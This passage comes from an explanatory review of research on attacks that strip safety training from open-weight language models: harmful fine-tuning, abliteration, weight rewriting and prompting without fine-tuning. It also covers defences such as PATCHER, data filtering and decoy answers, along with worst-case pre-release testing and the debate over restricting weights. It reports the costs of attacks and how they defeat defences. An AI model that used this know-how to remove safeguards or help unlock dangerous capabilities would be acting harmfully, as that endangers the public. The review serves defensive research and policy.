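One possible remedy is to simulate longer attacks during training. TAR can't do this cheaply, because it runs a new simulated attack for every outer update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as a vector δ, and reuses that vector for many updates. Each update reduces

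α · L(θ + δ; D_safe) + (1 − α) · L(θ; D_safe)

where L is the loss on a set of safe answers, D_safe. The first term asks for safe answers after the simulated attack and the second asks for them before it, with α setting the balance.

The paper supports this with a bound on σ, the relative error in the correction that the defender computes:

σ ≤ η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)) + O(η²)

T_train is the number of simulated steps, and T_test is the number the real attacker takes. η is the learning rate, or step size. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the slopes of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful slope relative to the safe one. O(η²) covers terms that become negligible when η is small. Longer simulations shrink the second term, and a further result shows that reusing δ adds only an error of order η².

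The bound assumes, in the defender's favour, that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation and takes at least as many steps. Even then, the first term grows with T_test, however long the simulation was. The bound also concerns the quality of a training signal, so it doesn't guarantee that the attacked model will refuse.

In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on what the attacker trained on. With one set of harmful examples, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. With a second set the figures were 37.1% and 70.4%, and with a third 71.4% and 76.1%. The reductions of 53% to 68% in the paper's abstract come from the first set. PATCHER still did better than the other methods in every comparison (TAR did worse than ordinary safety training). Longer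 simulations therefore seem to help, but an attacker could use the third set.

### Attackers who adapt or keep going

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, looked for a common reason why these defences fail. They point out that an attacker needs a model that gives harmful answers and still works, so a defence can target either requirement. Twelve of the 15 defences they surveyed, including TAR and RepNoise, use what they call anchoring, which is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the attack proceed but is meant to ruin the model's general ability in the process.

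The defences also rely on assumptions about the attacker. Some train the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights or internal representations, and others, like TAR, simulate a short attack. Some scramble the representations of harmful subjects that the model has at the time of training, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour. An attacker who has the weights does not have to keep to any of these conditions.

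The first version of the paper reported that adaptive attacks defeated every defence tested. The attacks exploited a gap in the designers' own tests, which had covered only attackers who pursued harmfulness and ignored the model's general ability. A later version, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, replaces those attacks with a simpler test in which the attacker just continues ordinary harmful fine-tuning. It covers six defences, not including TAR, on four models at three learning rates. The longest runs made three passes over 9,000 examples, far more than the 100 that Yang's group needed in 2023 but still well within reach of a determined person.

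Harm scores, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, the scores began to rise about as early as they did without a defence.

The one exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harm score of Zephyr 7B, another open-weight chat model, below 0.07 throughout. However, VAA lowered the model's general ability from 0.66 to 0.43 before any attack, and it protected the other models much less well. Each run used a single random seed, which is a weakness given what Qi's group had found. Zloczower and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

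Some attacks don't require fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simple methods that use very little compute raised attack success rates on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

Some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning too slow to be worthwhile by controlling the convergence rate, the speed at which training approaches its goal. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results that it describes as fundamental limits of this approach. These results don't rule out every defence, and the paper recommends work on cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture.

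### What a higher price achieves

Even a defence that eventually fails might be worth having if it makes attacks expensive. Tamirisa's team defends TAR partly on these grounds, while conceding that attackers can eventually get around it and that developers cannot "unrelease" a model. Raising the cost of an attack from 50 cents to $5,000 would stop most casual misuse if every attacker had to alter the model themselves, but one person can pay the $5,000 and upload the result for everyone else to download. A defence therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share, and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest that many people are willing.

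Making safety training more expensive to remove can still delay the first good unrestricted copy of a model, which appeared 20 days after release for Llama 3 70B. The delay helps if others can use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the model could help attackers find. The added expense also matters more for specialised models that few people want to unlock, and for attackers who need an unusual modification that nobody has shared.

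An attacker who finds a defended model too expensive to alter, or too weakened by its defence to be useful, can instead download an undefended one of similar ability. Unless the developers of all comparable open-weight models adopt a defence, attackers need to pay only for unlocking the cheapest one.

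## Removing dangerous knowledge and testing before release

Some researchers have stopped trying to make refusals permanent. Even if anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer can still limit what the model knows, or test what it can do with its refusals removed before publishing the weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on a full set of texts and others on a set without dual-use biology, which is knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons.

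Its filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data, and more than 90% do. The rest go to a small text classifier, which the team trained on 198,184 documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is unsafe, and the filter drops those above a set threshold. Because the keyword search handles most of the text, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

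The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, over 8% of the pretraining documents. This discarded a lot of harmless biology to avoid missing anything. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it removed 5% of documents instead of 9%.

O'Brien's team also found a flaw in the biology questions of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa's group had used for TAR. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far more than random guessing, so O'Brien's team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer.

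The team then fine-tuned the models on text similar to what the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it soon undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal representations of a dangerous subject.

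The computing for such an attack is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run costs about $50, less than BadLlama's budget. But while a hundred examples were enough to make an unfiltered model reveal information it had already learned, an attacker has to train a filtered model on the missing information itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. However, nobody has measured how good the material must be, and the first person to assemble it could share it.

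The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper doesn't support a claim that strong. It acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

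Filtering also fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given each paper's abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from doing well, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts that supplied the information. An attacker who can find the information with a search engine can read it directly, so this weakness matters mainly when the model can do something with the information that the attacker can't.

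Filtering also does not replace refusals. Other groups have found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, it would do little about several categories that BadLlama tested, including harassment, hate speech and misinformation, because they require hardly any specialist knowledge.

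### Protein models, where the data is public

Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence, much as a chat model learns to predict words. Developers usually release them with open weights, and the safeguard they prefer is filtering the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, for instance, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

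Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. The filter selectively limited performance on viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, while the gains for other proteins were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). But most of the filter's effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and scores for the influenza family barely changed.

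Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning the smaller, 650-million-parameter model cost about $15 at the same hourly rate. Viral sequences are mostly public, so an attacker doesn't face the data costs that may protect a filtered language model.

The paper concludes that filtering is "not durable" against fine-tuning, whereas AISI writes "not necessarily durable". The paper's wording fits its evidence better, since recovery was cheap at every model size tested. AISI's wording allows for much larger models, where the cost of recovery might become an obstacle, and for subjects where the data is hard to get. Both statements are about skill in predicting viral proteins, and nobody has yet been able to work out what level of biological risk that skill implies.

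### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that removing all information about dangerous texts from a model's weights is not enough to guarantee a minimum number of steps an attacker would need to teach it the subject. They measure this as mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the texts that the filter removed.

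The proof relies on the fact that different sets of weights can make the same model. Someone can increase some numbers and decrease others so that every input still produces the same output. These versions contain the same information, but fine-tuning changes them at different speeds. Let τ(θ) be the number of steps an attack needs on weights θ, and let T_g(θ) be one of the equivalent versions. Any guarantee B that depends only on the amount of information, γ, must then satisfy

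B(γ(θ)) ≤ min_g τ(T_g(θ))

The guarantee can therefore be no stronger than the version that is easiest to attack. In an extreme example from the paper, the model's last layer returns the same output for every input. This hides the model's ability, but the earlier layers are intact, and a single training step brings the ability back.

The team also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 58.5% on the training questions and the unfiltered model 68.9%. When the team rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form before fine-tuning, it scored 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the weights were written.

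On questions left out of the training, rewriting the weights raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The attack was far shorter than the original ones, and there were only three runs of each version. But the rewriting needed no extra data or training, so the original tests probably overstated how much work an attacker would have to do.

### Making the attacked model unreliable

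O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology into the training texts, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, uses falsehood as a backup to refusals. The released model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones properly, but once someone removes its refusals, it tends to give fluent answers with a critical error.

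The defender trains this behaviour in while simulating abliteration, the direct weight edit behind thousands of altered models on Hugging Face. The first stage minimises the average of

−log π_A(θ)(d | x) − log π_θ(ρ | x) + 2 · KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₀)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to request x, and A(θ) is the model's weights after the simulated attack. The decoy d is a convincing answer with one critical detail falsified, and ρ is the original model's refusal. The formula rewards decoys after the attack and refusals before it. The last term, calculated on harmless requests, penalises the model for drifting from the original, θ₀.

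In the second stage, the defender draws 16 answers to each request from the attacked model and has another model judge them. Training then minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

where w is a fatally flawed answer, l is a usable one, and π and π_ref are the attacked states of the current model and a reference copy. This resembles the comparison that Meta used to train its reward model, except that it favours the wrong answer. The constant β controls how strongly.

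In an experiment with a harmless marker phrase, only the model trained under simulated attack reliably produced the phrase after a real attack. Its rate rose from 0.55% of answers before the attack to 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

Russinovich tested eight models on chemical and biological requests. An answer counted as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Seven models met the targets set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. For the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, only 20% of answers had fatal flaws.

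An attacker can ask the same question many times and look for agreement among the answers. The table gives results for the three models on which the study could measure this reliably, using 64 answers to each of 24 requests.

| Model | Fatal flaws without defence | Fatal flaws with defence | Fully usable procedures rebuilt from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25.0% |
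| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

The defence therefore makes single answers from Qwen3.5-27B unreliable but does little against a patient attacker. It works much better on Qwen3-14B, where the same method rebuilt usable procedures for 18 of the 24 requests without the defence and for 2 with it.

BadLlama's first claim still holds in *Fool's Gold*, since refusals are as cheap to remove as before. The paper challenges the second claim, that an altered model keeps its abilities, but its challenge is limited to dangerous requests. A test that checks only whether a model complied would not detect this loss of ability. In 14 of 16 comparisons, StrongREJECT scores for the defended models' answers were within 0.18 of those for the undefended models. High attack success rates like those in the earlier studies would likewise be little evidence that a model with this defence could still answer dangerous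 requests well.

The defence has no effect on someone who gets round the refusals with a clever prompt instead of by editing the weights. It also works only if the attacker has no better source. For example, further training on unverified answers from another model cut Qwen3-14B's rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 30%. A developer who has already published an undefended version gains nothing from adding the defence later, because attackers can use the earlier version.

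Wrong answers can also be dangerous. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads an altered copy could also receive confident falsehoods, so developers would have to disclose the defence.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Gade suggested in 2023 that developers remove a model's safeguards before testing what it can do. OpenAI went further before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It removed the refusals of the 120-billion-parameter version, then trained that version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars,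 thousands of times what BadLlama cost.

Refusal rates fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the altered model beat the estimated expert score of about 20%. The normal model scored zero because it refused to answer, and an ordinary safety test would have recorded only that score.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, its own closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.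 In cybersecurity it scored below o3 on every test, and extra training barely helped, mostly because it managed time and tools badly.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, and that its cyber abilities were well below OpenAI's "High" threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison was reasonably cautious, since the rival open models hadn't had the same extra training and could probably have scored higher with it. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. It also didn't try adding back the texts it had filtered out of pretraining, which the paper says might have raised the scores.

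The study also offers some evidence on mild filtering. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology after OpenAI removed their refusals. Halving the data on a subject therefore seems to achieve little, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

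Testers have since assessed much stronger models. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. The model beat all the expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. If open models reach this level, a test like the one for gpt-oss could produce much less reassuring results.

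### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, offer developers free software for a simpler version of this test. It removes a model's safeguards, then estimates the model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on WMDP × compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the increase in a model's effective dangerous capability, which is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, when its safeguards are removed. If a model answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly and removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 5% to 95%, its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of 0.77.

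The team applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. With safeguards in place, most models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, which kept their effective capability below 0.05, though Llama 3.3 70B complied more often. Without safeguards, effective capability grew steadily with size. A developer who tests only the safeguarded model would therefore usually miss most of the growth in what an attacker could get by removing the safeguards.

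The formula is crude. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a model with no hazardous knowledge that complied with every request would still score 0.25. The formula would also miss a defence like *Fool's Gold*, because those models still comply and pick the right answers on WMDP, but write incorrect procedures.

Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what developers had disclosed as of mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported a brief check of how often Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about subjects such as fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. The team knew of no tests that any of the three had run with safeguards removed. OpenAI's disclosure for gpt-oss is a clear improvement on this.

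### Should developers restrict open weights?

BadLlama's companion post argued that a developer who can't limit a model's behaviour should limit its distribution. One objection is that closed models have the same weakness if their developers sell fine-tuning. Qi's group showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a lower cost than the computing later needed to remove Llama 3 8B's safety fine-tuning. Restricting the release of weights would not prevent this. It would also give up the benefits of openness, which O'Brien and colleagues list as transparency, research and less concentrated power. And when similar models are already available, withholding one more changes little. On this view, it makes more sense to police fine-tuning services and strengthen defences against the attacks themselves.

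The case for restriction is that the developer of a closed model can still act after something goes wrong. It can limit access or withdraw the model entirely, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result undermines the claim that removing safeguards always costs less on open models, but OpenAI could still intervene afterwards. An open model's safeguards must also withstand attacks invented after its release. Fourteen months after the original study, Rosati and colleagues published a way to speed up attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

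For models that could cause severe harm, the stronger argument is that a mistaken release can't be undone. This matters much less for a model like Llama 2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is compared only with what is already available, a series of models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

How long a restriction delays wide access depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. A company that keeps its weights private therefore delays wide access to a given level of ability by only months, unless other developers also withhold theirs.

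Developers can also release only part of what they build. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to specialised biological models, or to the data that would restore what was filtered out of a model. They also describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during pretraining, so the developer can delete those weights from the public copy and keep the full model for trusted users. Such restrictions are much less useful if outsiders can rebuild what the developer withheld. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of how well AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information.
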